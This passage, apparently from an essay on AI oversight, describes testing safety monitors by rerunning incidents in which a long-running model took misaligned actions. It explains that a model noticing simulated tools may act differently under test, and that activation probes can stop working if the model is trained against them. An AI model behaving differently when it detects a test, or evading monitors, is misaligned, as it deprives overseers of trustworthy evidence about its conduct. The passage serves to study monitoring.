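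Developers can also test new monitors by rerunning old incidents. OpenAI reran a small set of environments in which its long-running model had misbehaved, and its new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions. OpenAI judged all the missed actions to be low severity. Seismologists can also test a new detector on recordings of old earthquakes, but they can't rerun an earthquake to get new data.

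The problems above can also affect these methods. A rerun is a kind of test, and a model that notices a flaw in the simulated tools may act differently from how it did the first time. The developer can check for this by having the model continue sessions in which it is known to have misbehaved and counting how often it misbehaves again. If it misbehaved once in a real session and never in 1,000 reruns, either the original event was very rare or something in the simulation has changed the model's behaviour. A probe that reads activations on real traffic avoids this problem because it doesn't need a simulation. But it may stop working if the developer trains the model against its alarms.
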